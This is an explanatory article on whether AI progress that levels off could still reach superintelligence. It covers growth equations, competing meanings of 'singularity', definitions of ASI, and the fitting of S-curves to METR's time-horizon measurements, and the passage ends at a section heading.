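# Whether AI progress that levels off could still produce superintelligence

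## What do "plateau", "superintelligence" and "singularity" mean here?

A plateau in AI progress is a level at which the abilities of AI systems stop rising. Few people in the debate doubt that AI will eventually reach one, because no physical process grows forever. They disagree about when that will happen and how high the level will be.

Sceptics often argue that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, so AI progress will slow and flatten before it reaches alarming levels. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to figures from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On the fitted curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and has slowed since. The paper also calls continued exponential growth plausible.

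The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that exponentials do bend, but the slogan doesn't show when. He puts the fit by Ge and colleagues first in a list of levelling-offs that forecasters announced too early. Others reply that the slogan also doesn't show whether AI progress will level off below human ability, a little above it or far beyond it.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

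Let $A$ stand for some measure of what AI systems can do, and $dA/dt$ for the speed at which it rises. The simplest growth equation is the exponential:

$$dA/dt = kA$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and the speed is proportional to the level already reached, so $A$ doubles at regular intervals. It eventually passes any given level, but it is finite on any date.

Hyperbolic growth is more violent:

$$dA/dt = kA^r \quad \text{with } r > 1$$

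Doubling $A$ now more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose $A$ starts at 1, $r$ is 2 and $k$ is 0.1 per year. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, the third fifteen months, and the infinite series of doublings takes ten years in total. $A$ grows without limit as year ten approaches, and the equation has no finite value for that date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Writers on AI usually get this kind of equation by assuming that AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

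*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows that growth can be faster than exponential without producing a singularity. Ord adds up the time that each small gain in $A$ takes, from the starting level to infinity. A singularity exists only if the total is finite. For the equation $dA/dt = A \log A$, the total is infinite. Its solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, so it overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite on every date.

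Logistic growth is the textbook S-curve. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised it in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food or space:

$$dA/dt = kA(1 - A/K)$$

The new symbol $K$ is the plateau level, or ceiling. The bracket is the fraction of $K$ that $A$ has not yet reached. When $A$ is at 1% of $K$, it grows at 99% of the percentage rate it would have with no ceiling, so the curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. The percentage rate falls to half of its no-ceiling value when $A$ reaches half of $K$, and to a tenth when $A$ reaches 90%.

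The amount that $A$ gains per year peaks when $A$ equals half of $K$, and this is the inflection point. Before it, each year adds more than the last; after it, each year adds less. A date for the inflection point is therefore also an estimate of the ceiling: a logistic curve that passed its inflection in June 2025 must flatten out at twice the level it had then. (The factor of two belongs to the logistic equation. Other S-shaped curves can be lopsided.)

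The table shows how $A$ changes under each of the three equations when $A$ starts at 1, with $k$ at 0.1 per year, $r$ at 2 and $K$ at 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 7.4 | none | 7.3 |
| 50 | 148 | none | 129 |
| 70 | 1,097 | none | 523 |
| 100 | 22,026 | none | 957 |

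The ceiling of 1,000 is arbitrary. The equation does not fix $K$, and a curve with a ceiling of ten or a billion is also an S-curve.

Real growth need not follow one equation throughout. Ord expects that if hyperbolic growth happens, a hyperbolic equation would fit one stretch of the path closely, then fit worse as $A$ neared some upper bound. The same curve can therefore include both explosive growth and a plateau.

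### What goes on the vertical axis

Any claim about a plateau depends on what $A$ measures. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so a graph of test scores flattens even if the systems continue to improve. Partly for this reason, METR introduced the time horizon, a measure with no built-in maximum because tasks can always be longer.

Many forecasts instead use effective compute, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times in computing per dollar, 2.5 times in spending on hardware and 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion, or ten orders of magnitude,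 though they warn that each of the three estimates is uncertain.

The ability of AI systems can grow at a different rate from the effective compute put into them. If each further step in ability requires ten times more effective compute than the last, ability grows linearly when compute grows exponentially. If ability is proportional to compute, it grows exponentially too. The plateau in dispute is in ability, which could level off while compute is still growing or because compute has stopped growing.

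### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that performs about as well as a median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, because current models already outperform people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) here means a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all fields that matter to people. This excludes systems that excel in only one field, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies of a program working in parallel, which is one reason to compare it with organisations rather than with an individual.

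Genewein and colleagues make the bar concrete by imagining tens of thousands of experts, as many as work in a large corporation or a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years together on a single problem. An ASI must reliably beat them and finish sooner, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because human performance rises as tools improve. People with unlimited tools could always build an ASI and hand it the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years of work with 2010 technology would not be enough to build an ASI.

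They also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI once a large group of people working alongside it can add nothing to its performance. They decided against it, partly because it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would then be obsolete. People would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

A wide gap separates the two definitions. A machine that matched human experts in every field but surpassed them in none would be well above AGI and would still fail the ten-year test. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a machine would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, but they don't name it. "Above human level" covers the whole gap, so AI could level off beyond any individual person and still fall short of ASI as they define it.

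Genewein and colleagues relate both labels to a continuous scale, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. They use it only to give the idea of "more intelligent" some theoretical basis, and nobody can measure a real system on it. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, and real systems can only approximate it. Any ASI would therefore score below AIXI and be subject to physical and mathematical limits, and Genewein and colleagues insist that it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

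Superintelligence in this sense is a level of capability, regardless of the rate of improvement. A system that reached that level after a century of slow work and never improved again would still meet the definition.

### The meanings of "singularity"

"Singularity" is a much looser word that covers several incompatible ideas. Its use for human affairs goes back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later recorded, spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in history. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished an intelligence explosion, an event horizon and accelerating change. He argued that the milder claims of these schools support one another, while the strong claims tend to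 contradict one another. The word also has a fourth, mathematical meaning.

"Singularity" can mean **a quantity that goes to infinity**, as at the vertical line in the hyperbolic equation. A plateau rules this out by definition, because a quantity that never exceeds $K$ cannot go to infinity. This is a minor result, however, since Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes the infinity will really happen. He suggests treating it as physicists often treat singularities in their equations, as a sign that the model must break down before that date and that something it left out must take over.

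The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an **intelligence explosion** in the mid-1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

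Good's idea doesn't require anything to become infinite. In Yudkowsky's strong version, the process is like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. It produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones "before it hits physical limits", so the claim itself includes a limit. A plateau would defeat Good's idea only if it came before machines had far surpassed people.

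In one sense, a "singularity" is a point beyond which people cannot predict the future. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he forecast that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with the champion chess program Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play as well as it does. By the same reasoning, people cannot foresee a world that smarter minds are shaping.

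Vinge expected a runaway, but he considered superhuman intelligence itself essential and did not think speed alone was enough. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast might never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time.

Vinge also described a plateau that would prevent the Singularity. In this scenario, designers cannot automate the growing complexity of their work, hardware performance curves level off in the early 2000s, and the world is left with some very powerful computers that never "wake up". The plateau prevents the Singularity because it comes at too low a level. If the same curves levelled off well above human intelligence, the Singularity as Vinge meant it would already have happened.

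**Accelerating change.** In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His Singularity is change so fast that it makes "a rupture in the fabric of human history". It would look like a rupture to people living through it, but Kurzweil wrote that, mathematically, growth rates "remain finite". The growth he described is double exponential, which has no singularity by Ord's test.

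In Kurzweil's theory, each method of building computers improves exponentially, levels off when it has exhausted its potential, and is replaced by another. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such method and expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 without ending the growth of computing, so one technology levelling off is not evidence against his theory. A final plateau, with no successor method, would end the acceleration and falsify any of his forecasts that lay above it, such as machine intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. But if the plateau were high enough, a rupture could still happen before progress reached it.

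A proof that nothing grows to infinity therefore rules out a singularity only in the mathematical sense, not in the other three. The senses are easy to confuse because, as Genewein and colleagues note, people now commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid take-off in AI, even one described by equations that contain no singularity.

Yudkowsky mentions another definition, from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. They defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He dismissed this as a label from which nothing follows. But it describes the inflection point of an S-curve, so by this definition a singularity can happen only if progress later slows.

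## Why would a plateau not rule out superintelligence?

An S-curve has a shape and a height, and the slogan that every exponential becomes an S-curve concerns only the shape. The reply to it has four steps:

1. The ability of AI systems will stop rising at some level, $K$.
2. The fact that growth stops does not determine $K$.
3. No known fact about minds or machines puts $K$ at human ability.
4. So "AI will level off" does not imply "AI will level off near us".

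Sceptics insist that growth will stop, but the logistic equation allows it to stop at any height, because it works with any value of $K$. These two points are enough to show that a plateau would not rule out superintelligence. A sceptic could accept that an S-curve may have any height, then offer a separate reason why AI progress will level off near human ability. The claim about human ability is meant to answer that objection. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a reason exists.

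This reasoning rebuts one argument for a low ceiling but gives no positive reason to expect a high one, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AI to stall next year. In a bolder version, $K$ could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, so it would be a coincidence for it to fall within the narrow human range. But this assumes that the human level is no likelier than any other, which is doubtful because people design AI systems, set their tasks and wrote much of the text they learn from.

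### Kurzweil and Chalmers on limits

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a rock to estimate how far computation could exceed the human brain's. He estimated that the particles in a one-kilogram rock are active enough to represent about $10^{42}$ calculations per second, if anyone could organise them. Dropping the rock to time its fall yields perhaps one useful calculation per second. He estimated that a computer would need about $10^{16}$ calculations per second to do what a brain does, which is 16 orders of magnitude above the rock and 26 below the limit for the same mass of matter. For memory, he placed the brain about halfway between the rock and the limit.

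Kurzweil's figures are rough, but correcting them would probably leave most of the gap in place. He estimates that copying every detail of how neurons respond would take $10^{19}$ calculations per second, which would remove only three of the 26 orders of magnitude. The weakness in his comparison is that calculations per second are only an input to intelligence. A machine could perform far more of them than a brain and still lack the methods to use them well. Nobody knows how to build a computer anywhere near that limit either.

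He also tied his date for the Singularity to a level of computing capacity. He forecast that by the early 2030s the computing power produced each year would roughly equal that of all living human brains, but said this would not yet be the Singularity. He chose 2045 because he expected the yearly figure to be a billion times greater by then. By his forecast, if growth leveled off in 2046, computing capacity would already have reached the level he set for the Singularity.

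In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) accepted that speed and intelligence cannot grow forever if current physics is right. They might still rise to the limit physics allows, and he thought it unlikely that human brains are even close to that limit. He wrote that the result would not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but would be "similar enough that the name is not altogether inappropriate".

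Chalmers's main argument involves three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argued that people will build AI within centuries unless disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. He also argued that AI will then lead to AI+, because people can usually improve on the methods that produced a technology, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, because more intelligent designers can design more intelligent machines.

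Chalmers saw little reason to think that people already occupy "a limit point in intelligence space", either because nothing can be more intelligent than a person or because no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones. He argued that it would be surprising if evolution had "recently hit or come close to an upper bound". He also argued that the space of possible minds has so many dimensions that some path to better ones probably exists, and that a designer can also jump to a promising design some distance away.

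AI progress could produce superintelligence and then stop for good. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100, the multiple that Chalmers offers as an example of superintelligence.

He regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. But the result depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. The table starts each series with the same 10% gain.

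| Size of each gain relative to the one before | Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 99% | about 17,000 |
| 100% | none |

Returns diminish and progress plateaus in each of the top three rows. To show that the ceiling is low, a sceptic also has to show how quickly returns diminish.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected to Chalmers that ever-smaller increases in intelligence add up to a finite limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that this gives no reason to think the increases do shrink. McDermott had said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if the two were even close, though he admitted that he had no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible.

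Chalmers also had a fallback argument in case human thinking is already near the best that any algorithm can do. He considered a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would think no better than they did, but it would think about 158 million times faster and do the work of hundreds of minds at once. Chalmers suggested that such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, if not as far as people are above mice.

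### Reasons to expect a ceiling above human ability

Human brains evolved under constraints that don't apply to computers. In a comment on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Thomas lists several. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons fire between about 1 and 100 times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles a second. The post's author, who has a PhD in computational neuroscience, puts the brain's power use at 12 watts. The body has to get that power from food, but a company that wants more can build another server farm.

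These facts show that physics permits a better thinking machine than the brain, but not how much better. The 12 watts is also an advantage of the brain, which learns on far less power than a language model and from far less data. Thomas takes this efficiency as proof that better learning methods exist. The post's author replies that evolution may have programmed much of the brain in advance, in which case a child's few years of learning are only the last stage of a very long training run.

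Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power.

| Advantage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds. |
| Processing speed | More computing power makes a line of thought run faster, or lets many run in parallel. |
| Memory | A system can hold far more in mind than a person, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet. |
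| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while it is running. |
| Exact copying | Operators can duplicate a system together with everything it has learnt, and pause or restart the copies as needed. |
| Shared learning | Copies can pool their experience directly, even by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. |

Genewein and colleagues mention disadvantages too. Analogue computation, which brains do, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. The researchers also cite N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world because speech is so slow that people must compress what they know to pass it on. A machine that exchanges data at high speed may never need to do this. Training on human writing seems to give models some of the resulting abstractions, but the researchers are unsure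 whether it gives them enough.

Most of the listed advantages concern speed and quantity. A thousand fast copies of a mediocre mathematician might still miss a proof that a great one would find, so the list is evidence for a high ceiling only to the extent that quantity turns into ability. Accordingly, Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau around the human level unlikely, at least for groups and organisations of AI systems.

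That qualification allows for a single system to level off near human ability, but the claim is that large numbers of such systems working together would not level off there. If effective compute keeps growing at the recent pace for another decade, operators could in principle run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, which is more than one for each person alive. But ASI must outperform a group of tens of thousands of human experts, so a collective that only surpassed any individual person would not qualify. Genewein and colleagues base their judgement on the advantages in the table and on theory, and did not measure how large AI collectives perform. They add that AI built with current methods may equally reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

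### Kevin Kelly's objections

Asking how high a plateau would be assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The writer Kevin Kelly rejects this assumption in *The AI Cargo Cult* (*WIRED*, 2017). He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is poor at much else. Kelly thinks of minds as mixtures of many abilities, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He adds that engineering involves trade-offs, so a device that does everything does nothing as well as a specialised one. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

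Chalmers had already tried to make his argument without a single scale of intelligence. He claimed that it still works if one ability can be used to improve itself, as when better programmers can write better programmers, and if raising that ability far enough also raises one that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Whether abilities are linked in this way is an open question. Chalmers found the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

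The definition of ASI avoids the problem by comparing machines with people task by task. Kelly's point about trade-offs is a better objection to the definition, because a single design may never outperform people at virtually every task. But he grants that machines *as a class* outdo people physically, and Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to consist of millions of instances. If these were specialists that together outperformed people at nearly every task, they would qualify as an ASI.

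Kelly's argument about numbers is stronger. Ord points out that people who agree on how to rank AI systems could still disagree about how far apart to place them. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating system, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which they have improved exponentially. "A thousand times smarter than a person" therefore has no fixed meaning, and it is more informative to describe the height of a plateau by what the systems can do than by any such multiple.

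Kelly also objects that nobody has shown that intelligence can expand without limit. Temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so he expects reason to be finite too. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asks. People who expect a high plateau already assume that intelligence is finite, so they disagree with him only about where the limit lies. Kelly himself notes that calculators surpass people at arithmetic and search engines surpass them at recall, so the human level is not the maximum for those abilities. It is still possible that no *combination* of abilities could be much better than ours, but Kelly gives no evidence for this. It would also require the limit to lie where evolution stopped, which Chalmers thought would be surprising.

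### Human knowledge as the ceiling

Anyone who argues that AI will level off near human ability needs a reason why the limit would depend on humans, and human knowledge is a good candidate. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* acknowledges that the dispute is about when the curve flattens, and predicts that limits will take hold at "our level of knowledge, give or take a magnitude".

The reasoning is based on several bottlenecks. Chips are improving more slowly than they used to. Better algorithms help, but the largest gains tend to come early. In sorting, the biggest improvement was from BubbleSort in 1956 to QuickSort in 1959, and improvements since then have been smaller. Extra computing power is also of little use without extra data. If developers have already trained their models on a tenth of all books and web pages, using the rest would give them ten times as much data. But models need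 exponentially more data for each equal step in performance, so they would improve only modestly. After that, AI would have to discover new things by experiment, which takes time however clever the experimenter is. Kelly makes the same point about physics, arguing that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles.

The author concludes that AI probably has an upper limit at the level of a very intelligent person who knows everything humanity knows. Nobody like that has ever lived, so even this sceptical estimate puts the limit above every individual human. That limit may or may not fall short of superintelligence. Millions of copies of such a mind, working at machine speed, might outperform the large groups of experts in the definition of ASI. The author replies that copies can divide up the work but must still wait for measurements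 from the real world.

That reply is strongest in fields such as biology, where researchers must wait for cells to grow, and weakest in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory. Genewein and colleagues cite mathematics that OpenAI's models produced in 2026, including hundreds of manuscripts and a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Many of the manuscripts are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. If the results hold up, they go beyond anything in the books that the models learnt from, and existing human knowledge does not strictly limit what models can do in mathematics. It could still limit them in fields where answers are hard to check, depending on the constraints of data and training.

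Thomas accepts that progress will follow a sigmoid but expects it to level off "at far stronger than human level", while the author concedes that the argument about algorithms is the weakest of the set.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that every natural process that looks exponential eventually proves to be an S-curve. He states that once the curve begins to deviate from the exponential, growth can continue only to about ten times the level already achieved. He thus goes further than the usual claim that exponential growth must end, by estimating where it ends.

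A factor of ten could come from the mathematics of the logistic curve. If the curve started far below its ceiling $K$, the percentage by which it has fallen below the exponential equals the percentage of $K$ it has reached. A curve that is 10% below its exponential is therefore at a tenth of $K$ and can still grow tenfold. But if an observer counts a shortfall of 1% as the beginning of the deviation, the curve can still grow a hundredfold from that point. The tenfold figure also applies only if AI has reached the 10% point on its curve, which is a question about fitting curves to data.

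"The Slowdown Hypothesis", by Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, appeared in the same collection as Modis's chapter, Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). Plebe and Perconti don't think that philosophical objections rule out human-like machines, but they read the recent history of AI and neuroscience as pointing to a slowdown rather than an explosion. A slowdown by itself is compatible with a ceiling at any height, as the series of shrinking gains shows. It would count in favour of a low ceiling only if progress slowed *because* machines were nearing human ability. Progress since 2012 has not fit the hypothesis well. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that performance on many benchmarks had accelerated in recent years.

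### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord sorts the things that could stop AI from improving into six kinds of ceiling:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- *Intelligence per unit of resource.* The best possible hardware and algorithms would still have to run on the matter and energy within reach. The Solar System has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
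- *The hardware paradigm.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *The algorithmic paradigm.* The best possible neural network may get much less intelligence out of the same computing power than some other kind of program would.
- *Training data.* The data that developers have, or could collect in time, leave out much of what people know but don't put into words, so a very intelligent system could lack particular skills.
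- *Earlier stalls.* Flaws in the AI that starts the process could halt the climb before it reached any of the other limits.

Engineers might get past the limits of a hardware or algorithmic paradigm by inventing a new one, as Kurzweil expected, but no invention would lift the limits of intelligence itself. Ord warns that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume it would improve until it reached those limits, and then treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The AI could stop improving well before then, and systems with different starting points might reach different levels of intelligence.

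He describes the slowdown with a general equation in which one term drives growth and another holds it back:

$$dA/dt = f(A) - g(A)$$

At first the braking term $g$ is close to zero, and growth looks explosive. As $A$ rises, $g$ catches up with $f$, and growth stops at the level where the two are equal. $g$ might increase because the system is nearly perfect and has little left to improve. It might also increase because the system has become so large and complicated that each further change is harder to make, in which case growth could stop far below the best possible level.

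## Can the height of the plateau be read from the progress so far?

Even if no known fact about minds or machines fixes the ceiling, we might still be able to estimate it from past progress. Forecasters in many fields do this by fitting S-curves to unfinished growth. Their fits become fairly reliable once growth has clearly slowed, but before that, curves with very different ceilings look almost the same.

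### Three ceilings and one early curve

Let human-level ability be 1. An AI system starts at 0.01, and its ability at first doubles every year. On a logistic curve, its ability after $t$ years is

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K/0.01 - 1)\,2^{-t}}$$

The table compares a ceiling 50% above human level with ceilings a hundred times and a million times human level.

| Year | $K$ = 1.5 | $K$ = 100 | $K$ = 1,000,000 |
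|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 6 | 0.451 | 0.636 | 0.640 |
| 8 | 0.948 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 9.29 | 10.2 |
| 15 | 1.49 | 76.6 | 328 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 99.1 | 10,377 |
| Years to reach human level | 8.2 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

After four years, the curve with the lowest ceiling is 9% below the other two. Those two differ by less than 0.2%, although one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of a million. The gap between them doesn't reach 10% until ability is about ten times human level, so an observer whose measurements were off by 10% couldn't tell which ceiling applied before then.

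A low ceiling shows up in the data sooner than a high one. By year six, the curve with the lowest ceiling is already 30% below the others, even though ability on it is still less than half of human level. If a logistic curve is still within 10% of the exponential it follows at first, its ceiling is at least ten times the present level. Early data can rule out a ceiling just above today's systems, but they can't distinguish one high ceiling from another.

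The example is also easier than real forecasting, because the observer knows the initial growth rate and that the curve is logistic. A real forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same few points, and a slightly lower growth rate looks much like an early bend.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how large the errors get. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling is less than 20%, with 90% confidence. That is a respectable forecast, but it requires data up to the inflection point, which is halfway up a logistic curve. Forecasters also can't tell whether their data cover half of the curve without some idea of the ceiling.

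Estimates of the plateau's height also tend to be too low. Modis (2007) warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that fitting programs generally make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensates by running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low ten years later, which was within the error he expected. His warning is notable because he also proposed the tenfold limit on further growth.

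Epidemiologists have the same difficulty, even though they know that the size of the population limits the number of infections. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) note that standard models of infection can reproduce past data remarkably well with suitable parameters. But when they fitted a model to Spain's COVID-19 figures, they could not tell from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or even whether the measures in force would end the spread. They conclude that forecasters can confidently give only probabilities of different outcomes.

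Knowledge from outside the curve can help estimate the height of a plateau. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the final size became stable only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But Zika depends on mosquitoes, which become scarce there from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. When the modellers fixed the turning point close to its true date, their estimate of the final size was close to the one based on complete data. For AI, comparable knowledge would have to be about computing, data or training methods.

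### The S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

Ge and colleagues looked for an inflection point in AI progress by fitting a logistic curve to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 models. METR counted all 15 as state of the art, and they ran from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve had three adjustable numbers: the ceiling, the steepness and the date of the inflection point, which the fit put at 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, the typical error is about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

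Ge and colleagues concede that this isn't a fair comparison. They measured the errors on the same models they had used for the fit, because there were too few to hold any back. They also fitted their curve to the horizon itself, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. Scoring both in minutes favours the S-curve and gives the latest models nearly all the weight. A 100% error on the first GPT-4, which had a horizon of about five minutes, adds 29 to the sum of squared errors. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 300.

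METR had also tried a logistic curve and, as Ge and colleagues report, found an inflection point far in the future. In its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it doesn't rely on such fits because small differences in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). The two attempts illustrate this problem, since they used the same measure but placed the inflection point on opposite sides of the present.

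Ge and colleagues write that data alone cannot settle the question. The title of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is bolder, but the paper's stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own.

They also give no figure for the ceiling, but the date of the inflection point implies one. On the original set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June. The ceiling is twice that, or about 205 minutes. That plateau would be well below human level, since professional programmers carry out projects that take weeks.

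On the same tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this estimate alone could not rule out a ceiling of 205 minutes. The fit covers 15 models but not Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its tracker in December 2025, before the preprint appeared in February 2026.

Later measurements narrow the range of plausible ceilings. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file, gives a time horizon of about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the latter. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

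These later figures come from a different set of tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Raising the implied ceiling by the full 55% brings it to about 5.3 hours, which is at the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than half of its central estimate.

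The single S-curve therefore probably proved too low eleven days after the date on the preprint, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker. But the failure of a low-ceiling forecast is not evidence that the ceiling is very high or that there is none. The intervals are so wide that a logistic curve with a ceiling of a few hundred hours might fit all of these readings.

The measured trend had been speeding up. In METR's figures from January 2026, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The new tasks account for part of the difference, but even on the old tasks the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. (A doubling time of 89 days would mean growth of about seventeenfold a year.) Its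 author still expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power.

METR's suite may be unable to show whether that happens. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and the tracker now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR has measured how long people take on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the other 26. When Metavert read the data file on 6 October 2026, the latest update in the tracker's log was from 8 May. A graph built on this suite could go flat at around 16 hours even if the models continued to improve.

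A newer estimate covers a different quantity, the length of task that a model can complete without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because their task suite is also nearly saturated, but progress was again faster than forecast.

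### S-curves on top of S-curves

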